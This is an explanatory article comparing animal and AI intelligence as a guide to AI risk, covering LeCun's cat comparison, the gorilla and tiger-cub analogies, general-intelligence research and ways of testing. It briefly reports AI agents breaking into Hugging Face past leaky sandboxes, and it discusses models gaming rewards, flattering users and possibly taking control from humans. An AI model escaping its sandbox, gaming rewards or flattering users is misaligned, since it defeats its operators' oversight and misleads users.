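# Animal intelligence as a guide to AI risk, compared on generality, planning, tool use and self-modification

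## How animals are used in arguments about AI risk

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with animals. Some use an animal as a yardstick for AI's abilities. Others cite dogs as evidence that people can control a strong animal, or gorillas and tigers as a warning that people may fail to control AI. The best-known yardstick is the house cat, which comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. In May 2024 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on the social network X that before "urgently" working out how to control AI much smarter than people, the field needs "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat".

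LeCun was answering Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI after co-leading its research on controlling AI more intelligent than humans. Leike thought the work urgent. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces a fuller text of LeCun's reply, in which he said that such urgency showed "an extremely distorted view of reality". He compared it to demanding, in 1925, safe airliners that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at near the speed of sound. Such aircraft would have been hard to make safe before anyone had invented the turbojet.

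LeCun had already compared language models to a cat in February 2024, in an interview in Dubai. He said a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons, each with roughly 2,000 connections, or synapses, which makes 1.6 trillion. The largest language models, the systems behind chatbots, had about as many adjustable numbers. "So maybe we are at the size of a cat", he said, and asked why the models were not as smart as one. He answered that the field was missing some large idea. The linguistics blog Language Log quoted him in *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) and cautioned that a living synapse is far more complicated than a number in a model, and that "smart" covers many abilities, including some that cats lack, such as summarising the news.

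The list of abilities usually cited in the cat comparison comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with LeCun, which Mind Matters dates to 11 October 2024. LeCun said that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, has persistent memory, can reason to some degree and can plan. The most advanced AI had none of these abilities, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He also said in the interview, which TechSpot covered too, that "you can manipulate language and not be smart". In his view, fluent language misleads people about AI's intelligence because they are used to finding it only in intelligent beings.

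### How a language model works

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. The network is a long calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next.

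The weights start out random. A training program then takes a passage of real text and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token a probability p, the program scores the error as −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. For example, if "mat" follows "the cat sat on the" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6. At 0.25, it would be about 1.4. The program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to shrink the error, then moves them all slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which LeCun estimates is more text than a person could read in half a million years (Brodsky, *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*). By the end, the weights store a great deal of grammar, facts and methods that nobody entered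 by hand.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. Dog owners use treats in much the same way when they train their dogs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun describes the version used for language models. The model produces many answers, people rate them, and the program adjusts the model's weights to favour the kind that people rated well. If the answer is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a machine can check it. Long tasks are harder to reward because the result comes late. A chess program gets no feedback on an opening move until the game ends, so the training method has to pass the result back along the whole sequence of moves.

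Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it. The model then starts every conversation in the same state and has to work from the text it is given, which is one reason to say it lacks persistent memory.

A model on its own only produces text. A programmer turns it into an AI agent by running it in a loop with software tools. The surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of available commands, and the model writes one, such as a command to open a web page or run some code. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to write the next command. The loop can go on for thousands of steps. In late 2026, the strongest agents, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. The same models have proved mathematical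 results that had been open for decades, and they write most of the code at the companies that make them.

### LeCun's position in 2025 and 2026

LeCun still compares AI with cats despite this progress, and he has since added rats to the comparison. "We can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence," he told a summit in Paris in February 2025. Brodsky, reporting on the speech, connects the remark with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find easy are often the hardest for machines. LeCun also argued that a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, has taken in as much information through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text. He concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

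LeCun thinks machines need a world model. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined this as a system that takes the present state of the world and an action it might perform, and predicts the resulting state. A machine with such a model can plan by predicting where different sequences of actions would lead and picking the one that ends closest to the goal. LeCun told the audience that almost no current agent can predict the outcome of its own actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". So although he has a low opinion of today's AI, he is not quite claiming that it is harmless.

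Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, saw little new in the proposal. He told Brodsky that AI researchers have used world models since the 1950s, and that recommending them was about as ingenious as suggesting that mathematics might help physics. The newer part of LeCun's programme is the way the model learns. A video contains too much detail for any system to predict every pixel of the next frame. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, first learns a compressed description of the scene that leaves out the unpredictable details, and then makes its predictions about that description. In a BBC interview recounted in The Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun gave the example of a pen balanced on its tip. A toddler knows that the pen will fall but not which way, and LeCun wants a machine that treats the pen the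 same way.

A version of this design has worked on a small scale. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, learned from large amounts of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. Its abstract, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025), describes robot arms in two laboratories picking up and placing objects by planning towards a picture of the desired result. The researchers had not collected data from those robots, or trained or rewarded the system for the particular task. The system planned actions in the physical world, though far less capably than a cat climbing a bookshelf.

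In November 2025 LeCun told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he was leaving. His new Paris company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, aims to build AI that understands the physical world as a child or an animal does, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Fortune (2025) described the planned systems as able to understand physics, keep persistent memory and plan complex actions, which covers most of the cat list. Investors put in $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In remarks published by Singapore EDB, LeCun has said that the company's prototypes have "some level of common sense". In the BBC interview that summer he still placed the best AI below a rat in its grasp of the physical world. He said AMI would spend the rest of 2026 refining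 its model and planned a first industrial use for 2027. On 29 October he and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which, by their account, a small model fed the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes the result as possible proof that size is not what makes a model good.

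The claim has become somewhat narrower. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that current AI does not come close to animals "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". That sentence omits memory and reasoning, which he had also listed in 2024. He also acknowledges there that some systems now generate many candidate answers and select the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search. But he has not conceded the larger point. In the BBC interview, he attributes success at code and mathematics to the reproduction of patterns from training data. He has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but he said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to it.

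Yann LeCun's view of the danger has not changed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When a reporter asked him that autumn about this and similar incidents, he said he had "zero concerns" and was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents had done what their operators asked, and blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them. He does worry about a handful of companies controlling AI, as he said in a lecture at Columbia University in October 2024 (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

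### The dog, the gorilla and the tiger cub

LeCun's comparison with a cat is about what AI can do now, and it doesn't address what would happen if somebody built a machine much cleverer than a cat or a person. While still at Meta, he argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that clever machines would take their goals from people. People would remain the "apex species", the phrase that gives The Decoder's *'Apex species'* its title.

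People cite the dog as an example of this kind of relationship. Its ancestors were wolves, large predators that hunt in packs, but a household can now leave a dog alone with the children. This change came from domestication, in which people shape a species over generations by controlling which individuals breed. They didn't need to understand a wolf's brain to do this. They kept and bred the animals that were easy to live with and drove off or killed the others, until puppies inherited tameness. People who think AI could be domesticated in the same way note that developers also keep the versions that behave well and discard the rest.

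Domesticating a species is different from taming an animal. A tame animal has got used to people during its own lifetime, but its young are still born wild. Most working elephants in Asia are tame, and people have never bred them into a domestic form. Domestication isn't always permanent. A population becomes feral when it goes back to breeding outside human control, as the mustangs of the American West did after their ancestors escaped from Spanish herds. The house cat is hard to classify because it chose its own mates for most of its history with people.

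In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares humans facing more intelligent machines to gorillas facing humans. He points out that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do with forests. People who clear those forests for timber or farmland need not dislike the gorillas living there. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines of substantially greater intelligence. He uses the gorillas' fate to ask what exactly would go wrong, not as proof that humans will fail. His own diagnosis is that engineers build machines to pursue fixed objectives that may not match what people want.

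Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, compares AI to a tiger cub. In an interview that CBS News published in April 2025, he likened humanity to the owner of a very cute cub. The cub is no threat today, but it will grow much stronger than its owner, and Hinton said the owner should worry unless they can be very sure that the adult will not want to kill them. The main difference from the dog comparison is that a hand-reared tiger is at best tame, with no generations of selective breeding behind it.

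One could accept both LeCun's comparison of AI to a house cat and Hinton's comparison of it to a tiger cub. A tiger cub may be no cleverer than a house cat, and Hinton is worried about the adult. The two disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end and will never grow into the tiger, and he expects whatever replaces them to be controllable by design.

Russell and Hinton both discuss catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or a permanent loss of human control. Russell's gorilla comparison is mostly about loss of control, since gorillas are still alive, while Hinton's comparison to a tiger that kills its owner is about death. In the same CBS interview, Hinton gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will eventually take control from humans.

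## Whether intelligence is one ladder or many separate abilities

Anyone who calls an AI system "below a cat" assumes that cats and AI systems belong on the same scale. Medieval scholars, drawing on Aristotle, arranged living things on such a scale, the *scala naturae* (Latin for "ladder of nature"), which ran from plants through the lower and higher animals to people. In the modern ladder view, intelligence is one general ability that species have in different amounts, and people have the most. If that is right, AI will have to pass the levels of the rat, the cat and the chimpanzee before it reaches ours, and knowing its current level gives some idea of how far it still has to go.

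The rival view treats intelligence as a collection of separate abilities. A system's strengths and weaknesses across them make up its cognitive profile, and one system can be better than another at some abilities and worse at others. A dog, for example, can follow a scent that no person would notice but can't do long division as a person can. On this view, we can't say whether a system is smarter than a cat without specifying which ability we are comparing.

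The profile view still allows some rankings. If one system beats another at every ability, it ranks higher however one combines the scores. But if each is better at something, as a language model is at summarising the news and a cat is at climbing a bookshelf, the ranking can depend on how one combines them.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose somebody scores a dog and a language model out of ten on six abilities. The scores below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

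| Ability | Dog | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through unfamiliar terrain | 9 | 2 |
| Finding things by smell | 10 | 0 |
| Remembering new experiences for weeks | 8 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 9 |
| Answering questions in words | 1 | 10 |
| Writing software | 0 | 9 |

To combine the six scores into one, the scorer multiplies each score by a weight that reflects how much that ability should count, then adds the results. The weights must sum to 1. If all six abilities count equally, the language model scores 5.5 and the dog 4.8. But a scorer who cares more about the physical world and lasting memory might split three-quarters of the weight equally among the first three abilities and the rest equally among the other three. The dog then scores 6.9 and the language model 3.6. The dog ranks higher whenever the first three abilities carry more than about 54 per cent of the weight.

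Choosing which abilities to list affects the overall score in the same way as choosing their weights. Splitting "writing software" into two programming languages would count the model's strength twice, and adding hearing would raise the dog's score.

LeCun's list of what cats have and AI lacks gives nearly all the weight to things cats do well, because he thinks intelligence consists of those abilities. He may be right, but his ranking of cats above AI depends on that theory, and someone with a different theory could rank the AI above the cat.

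If species that were good at one thing tended to be good at the rest, any sensible weighting of their abilities would rank them in much the same order. Psychologists have been arguing for decades about whether animal abilities are related in this way.

### Whether anyone can rank animal species

The British psychologist Euan Macphail proposed in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intellect, either in kind or in degree, and so cannot be ranked by it. Two species would differ in kind if one had a mental mechanism that the other lacked, and in degree if both had the mechanism but one used it more efficiently, for instance by learning faster or reaching a higher final score. Macphail accepted that species score differently in experiments, but he argued that nobody had shown the differences to come from intellect, because they might equally come from "contextual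 variables" such as perception and motivation.

Gibbons illustrate the problem. These small apes live in trees, and their hands suit swinging better than picking things up from a flat surface. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, gibbons did not pick up tools that experimenters laid on the ground, and so seemed unable to use them. When the experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily.

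Macphail suggested that people may be cleverer than other vertebrates only because they have an inborn device for acquiring language. LeCun's position is nearly the reverse, since he puts a cat well ahead of a machine that handles language fluently. If Macphail was right, cats and rats would be equally intelligent, so "below a cat" and "below a rat" would mean the same thing.

Macphail's colleagues mostly disliked the idea. Two of them called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition", the science that tests and compares the mental abilities of different species. More than thirty years later, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, reviewed a collection of new papers on the claim and found more support for it than one might expect. Nearly all the contributors accepted that there were no differences in kind, but most held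 that species do differ in degree. Bastos and Taylor, for example, used studies of birds to argue in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* that intelligence varies between species. The language explanation is also weaker now, because language looks like a combination of several abilities, many of which other animals have to some extent.

A ladder requires abilities to vary together as well as differ in degree. The main case that they do comes from Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*. They start from the well-established finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a single factor, called *g*, which typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in human test scores. In mice, the figure is between 30 and 40 per cent in most studies.

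These percentages can look impressive even when the abilities are only weakly correlated. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between pairs of abilities in animals and found an average of only 0.185, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They took this as fairly weak support for general intelligence. This low average is compatible with the percentages. If every pair among *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first factor accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variation. With the five tests in the usual set for mice and a correlation of 0.185, that is 35 per cent. With no correlation, it would still be 20 per cent.

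Finding *g* within a species also doesn't show that species can be ranked on a ladder. If some mice outperform others on every task, we learn how mice differ from one another, but not whether mice rank below dogs. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, tested 129 dogs and found a common factor above two narrower abilities, problem-solving and learning, but this factor likewise describes differences among dogs, not between species. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object to the whole approach, arguing that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and that Burkart and her colleagues were wrong to treat it as a trait that evolved.

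To compare species, researchers need a second factor, which Burkart and colleagues write as a capital *G*. It measures whether some species do better than others across many tasks. The best evidence for it comes from primates. One analysis pooled nine kinds of laboratory experiment on 24 groups of primates, and a single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings. The great apes ranked highest, and species with larger brains tended to score higher. But when other researchers compared 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks, they found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that scores from individual animals are noisy, and that the species were too similar for a general difference to be detectable alongside their specialised abilities. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since its supporters can attribute almost any negative result to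 a small sample.

Biologists who take an ecological view expect abilities to fit a species' way of life. Scrub jays hide food in many places and have to find it before it rots, so they benefit greatly from remembering what they hid, where and when. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that such skills evolve independently of one another and that there is no "one cognition". They complain that researchers tend to use the human mind as the standard. For example, a common test checks whether an animal will follow a pointing finger to hidden food. Most apes do badly at this, while domesticated animals can do it. But wild apes compete for food and would have little reason to expect anyone to tell them where it is, so their failure is a poor measure of their intelligence.

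The evidence fits the mixture that Burkart and colleagues propose, in which species combine specialised skills with some general ability, in proportions that vary between species. A rough ladder may well exist within the primates, but extending it to language models is much harder to justify. Primates share ancestors, a basic brain plan and many of the same problems, any of which could make their abilities rise and fall together. Language models share none of these, so a model's skill at arithmetic is no guide to its skill at physical tasks such as balancing.

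### Why animals and language models turned out differently

In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, tries to explain where the two kinds of profile come from. He describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences. Language models occupy a different part of the space because different pressures shaped them. The table lists the pressures he names and what he expects each to produce.

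| Pressure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| **Animals** | |
| Staying alive in a dangerous physical world | A continuous sense of an embodied self, and a drive to preserve it |
| Natural selection, including reproduction | Drives for power, status and dominance; fear, anger and disgust |
| Life in groups | Skill at reading other minds, forming bonds and alliances, and telling friend from foe |
| Balancing exploration against using what is already known | Curiosity, play and models of the world |
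| **Language models** | |
| Imitating human text | A "shape shifter" that can take on the style of any part of its training text |
| Reward for completing tasks | A tendency to guess what the task is really testing, in order to collect the reward |
| User approval | Flattery |

The last pressure comes from how companies choose between versions of a product. They give different versions to different groups of users and keep the one that more people come back to each day. This may favor a model that tells users what they want to hear.

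Karpathy also expects language models to be more uneven than animals, because an animal can die if it fails at any one of many tasks. An animal that faced ten dangers, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each, would survive them all about 35 per cent of the time. If its chance against just one danger fell to 10 per cent, its overall chance would drop to about 4 per cent, so natural selection acts strongly against such a weakness. If a model scored 90 per cent on each of ten kinds of test question and one score fell to 10 per cent, its average would fall only to 82 per cent. Training can therefore leave a model very weak at one task as long as its other scores stay high. Karpathy's example is counting the letter r in "strawberry", which earlier models notoriously got wrong.

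The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, because evolution can also leave gaps in an animal's abilities where they are seldom fatal. An animal only has to cope with the dangers of its own habitat. Burkart and colleagues describe a digging wasp that measures a hole before placing a larva in it, and that has to start the whole sequence again if something interrupts it partway.

Karpathy traces the drive for dominance to natural selection, and a language model has never had to compete for mates or territory. That supports LeCun's argument that AI will not want to take over just because it is intelligent. But Karpathy adds that the models are still partly rooted in animal intelligence, since they learn from what humans have written. They can therefore imitate an ambitious or vengeful writer. Training with rewards could also cause problems if a model found ways to collect them that its developers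 had not intended.

Karpathy offers no experiments for these claims, and he drew up the list after seeing how language models behave. His account therefore explains flattery and uneven skills after the fact, which is easier than predicting them. The claim he cares about most is that, in the long run, the objective matters more than the differences between brains and computers in materials and learning, because the objective determines what a system becomes as the shaping continues. He writes that people who miss this will be "stuck thinking about it incorrectly like an animal".

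In an October 2025 interview, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said "we're not building animals. We're building ghosts or spirits", meaning entirely digital entities that mimic people. He still thought developers could and should make them more like animals over time. One animal trait he found missing was continual learning, since a person can't simply tell a model something and expect it to remember. His claim that agents "just don't work" is outdated as of late 2026, but his point about memory has held up better because released models still normally have fixed weights.

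### How to test an unfamiliar mind

If abilities have to be measured one by one, a lot depends on the tests. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, warn that testers can miss an ability that a system has or credit it with one that it lacks. Animal researchers have made both mistakes, and AI researchers have made very similar ones.

Researchers once concluded that dogs lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. They had tested dogs with a task called invisible displacement, in which the experimenter puts a treat in a movable container, takes it to a place the dog cannot see, leaves the treat there and then shows the dog the empty container. A dog that understands what happened should look in the new place, but dogs often didn't. Later work showed that the container distracted them, so they kept track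 of it instead of the treat. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

Language models used to fail at adding large numbers, often because of tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. If numbers are cut into groups of three digits from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The last groups, 7 and 45, do not line up, so the model cannot simply add group to group. Cutting from the right gives 1, 234 and 567 for the first number and 12 and 345 for the second, and the groups line up. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which this change greatly improved the models' results. Language models have since proved theorems that were open for decades, so the earlier failures, which seemed to show that they could not reason about quantity, were a poor guide to what such systems could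 do with numbers.

People can also make the opposite mistake and credit an animal with abilities it lacks. In 1904, Germans hailed a horse named Clever Hans as the first thinking animal. He answered sums by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to read a clock and recognise playing cards. Sceptics suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could perform with the trainer away, and an official inquiry declared his abilities genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had explained the performance using two simple controls. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. He had been watching for a slight change in the questioner's expression when his taps reached the right number. Pfungst could not hide this change even when he tried. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities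 in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

Voudouris and colleagues point to adversarial images as an AI counterpart to Hans. A neural network may recognise objects in photographs more accurately than people do. A tester can then use the same calculus that trains a network to adjust the picture instead of the weights, nudging each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. People can't see the difference, yet the network may give the new picture a completely different label. Its accuracy had come largely from textures and patterns, and much less from the shapes a person would use. The comparison is imperfect because Hans needed somebody in front of him who knew the answer, while the network was using patterns that really are in the photographs. In both cases, people saw a correct answer and assumed it had been reached in the human way.

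A strict rule against crediting animals with too much would have prevented the mistake about Clever Hans, and psychologists have had one since the nineteenth century. Under Morgan's Canon, named after Conwy Lloyd Morgan, they should prefer an explanation in terms of "lower" mental faculties whenever one is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports that many philosophers now reject it as a general rule. It is often unclear which faculty is lower, and always preferring the lower one makes researchers more likely to underestimate animals, as they did with the gibbons and the dogs.

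A fair comparison has to guard against both mistakes. Before counting a failure, testers should present the task differently and see whether the failure persists. Asterisk compares the gibbons' hanging tools with a trick used with GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. GPT-3 often got word problems wrong, but adding "Let's think step by step" to the question could lead it to write out its reasoning and reach the right answer.

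Before counting a success, testers should rule out other explanations for it. With a language model, the most obvious is that the training text contained the test questions or very similar ones. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis addressed this by altering the questions. In one puzzle, "abc" changes to "abd" and the solver has to change "pqrs" in the same way. They kept the puzzle but rearranged the alphabet, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models of the time did much worse.

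It also helps to find out how a system got its answer. Mitchell's group gave people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new one, and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. When their grids were correct, the models stated the rule the designers intended about 70 per cent of the time, and people did so about 90 per cent of the time. Scoring only the grids would have missed this difference, and without the human results a reader might have assumed that people always solve such puzzles as intended.

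No test entirely avoids both crediting a system with abilities it lacks and missing abilities it has. Requiring stronger evidence makes the first mistake less common but the second more so. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the right balance depends partly on how much harm each mistake would do. A hospital choosing software to read scans should worry most about overestimating the software's skill. Missing an ability is the worse mistake when someone is checking whether a model could break into a power company's computers.

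## Generality in animals and in AI systems

Software that could break into a power company's computers would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else. Hinton's tiger and Russell's gorillas illustrate a different worry, that a system could be capable enough in many areas to cope with whatever people did to stop it. How far that worry applies to current AI depends partly on the AI's generality, the range of problems it can handle, including unfamiliar ones.

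That definition combines breadth, which is the number of kinds of task a system already does well, with adaptation, which is how quickly it masters new ones. A system can have one without the other. A Swiss army knife is useful for many tasks but cannot learn a new one, and a puppy learns fast although it can do very little.

### Two formulas for generality

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns this into a single number:

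Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far |
| μ | An environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards; it could be a maze, a card game or a stock market |
| E | All the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited |
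| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits about one in a million, so simple environments dominate the sum. The agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to find out by trying things, so the formula rewards adaptation. But it counts only the reward the agent collects, so an agent that arrived with millions of ready-made solutions would score as well as one that worked them out on the spot.

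Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. That program's length also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the choice of language can change the ranking of agents so much that the measure is "entirely subjective". The invented scores for a dog and a language model had the same weakness.

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, put adaptation first. He argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. The core of his formula is a ratio, averaged over a range of tasks:

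skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system had before it started learning the task, and experience is the information it took in while learning. Generalising is harder the more the final test differs from the practice. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and both start with 100 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 100 units of experience and the other 19,900, the first scores 100 times as high.

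A language model could easily rank above a dog on one of the two measures and below it on the other. The model can translate, write software, prove theorems and answer questions on thousands of subjects, far more than any dog can do, but it needed trillions of tokens of training text to learn these skills. On a task both could do, such as learning what a new word means, the dog may well score higher on Chollet's ratio.

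Whether a dog or a large model has had more information to learn from depends on what one counts. A dog's inheritance counts as prior knowledge, and its genome has about 2.4 billion letters, which at two bits each could hold at most 600 megabytes. A large model's training text runs to tens of terabytes. However, a grown dog has also spent years looking, listening and sniffing, and LeCun's estimate of how much a child takes in through the eyes suggests that this experience could amount to more data than the model's text. Chollet counts only information relevant to the task, which helps, but it is hard to say how much of a dog's life was relevant to learning a word.

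### What dogs can and cannot do

Dog owners and some researchers think dogs are unusually clever. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) checks this by comparing dogs with other members of three groups they belong to: carnivorans (the order of mammals that includes cats, bears and seals), animals that hunt in groups, and domestic animals.

A dog's most impressive sense is smell. Dogs can tell which way a scent trail runs and, under some conditions, can tell identical twins apart. But pigs may have an even better sense of smell, and Bräuer and colleagues report that elephants distinguish smells at least as well as dogs.

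Dogs are much worse at working out how objects affect one another. A dog will usually pull in food tied to a string that is laid straight out, but dogs tend to fail when several strings lie at an angle or cross. Raccoons seem to find string problems easy. Another research team gave a latched puzzle box to 140 animals from 39 carnivoran species, not including dogs. In their first three attempts, none of the three wolves opened it, but all three brown bears and six of the eight river otters did at least once. Dogs can learn many such tasks with training, but they seldom solve them at first sight.

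Dogs have a good sense of place. They can reach a familiar spot by a route they have never taken, even blindfolded, though they make some mistakes. Yet a dog that sees food just behind a barrier often won't walk away from the food to get around the barrier. Homing pigeons find their way over much greater distances than researchers have shown in dogs.

Dogs do best at social tasks. They follow a pointing finger better than chimpanzees do, and they learn by watching people and other dogs. But in one review of pointing experiments, the most successful animals were bottlenose dolphins and a grey seal. The evidence for copying another animal's movements is also clearer in dolphins and chimpanzees than in dogs.

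Lea and Osthaus concluded that there is "no current case for canine exceptionalism", and that a dog's mind is about what one would expect of a domesticated carnivoran whose ancestors hunted in packs. They call this an interim conclusion. Researchers have tested dogs far more than any other carnivoran, and the animals in different studies were often raised very differently, which can change the results.

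Lampe, Bräuer and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves*, controlled for upbringing by testing 12 wolves and 14 dogs that all lived in packs under the same conditions. They also tested 12 pet dogs. Each animal chose between two containers, one of which held food. In some trials the experimenter got the animal's attention and then looked or pointed at the right container. In others she reached for it or tried to open it without addressing the animal. In the causal trials she hid under the table, and the animal had to use physical evidence, such as the rattle of food in a shaken container or the slope of a board with something beneath it. Trials with no clue showed that the animals weren't finding the food by smell.

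All three groups did better than chance when the experimenter looked or pointed, but none did when she only reached. Only the wolves beat chance on the physical clues, even though they spent less time watching the table than the pack dogs. Pet dogs and pack dogs did about equally well throughout, so living in a human home seems to have made little difference.

Lampe and colleagues suggest that domestication weakened dogs' ability to solve physical problems alone. The evidence for such a specific effect is modest. The wolves did better than the pack dogs overall, but a statistical test showed no sign that their advantage varied between the kinds of clue. The sudden disappearance of the experimenter may also have unsettled the dogs. And wolves explore objects more persistently, so these wolves may have learned more about rattles and slopes during their lives.

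Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, timed 68 border collies as they found their way round barriers to food, and tested whether the dogs would follow a pointing finger and choose the larger of two helpings. Dogs that were quick round the barriers also tended to choose well. A general factor accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in scores, well below the 40 per cent or so typical of human tests, so a dog could still be good at one task and poor at another. Some of the factor may reflect keenness, since a hungry and confident dog would do better at everything. MacLean and colleagues, whose work Lea and Osthaus review, found that skills at cooperative communication go together in dogs, as they do in human infants but not in chimpanzees. MacLean's group suspected that the common cause was a calmer and more tolerant temperament, so temperament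 may also explain part of the general factor in dogs.

### What current models can and cannot do

Language models show a much stronger general factor than dogs. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) analysed the published test scores of more than 1,200 models and found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. But the models ranged from small hobby projects to large commercial systems, and a model with more training tends to do better on every written test. Comparing newborn puppies with grown dogs would produce a strong general factor for a similar reason. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Ryan Burnell and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted better than one.

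*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, four out of ten for vision, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

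Newer models have surpassed much of that profile, as their mathematical proofs and their results on unfamiliar games show. The profile is still useful for showing how uneven a system's abilities can be, because a system that was mediocre at everything could also have scored a total of 57 per cent. The list is also centred on human abilities. It omits smell and moving a body through the world, so a dog would score very badly on it.

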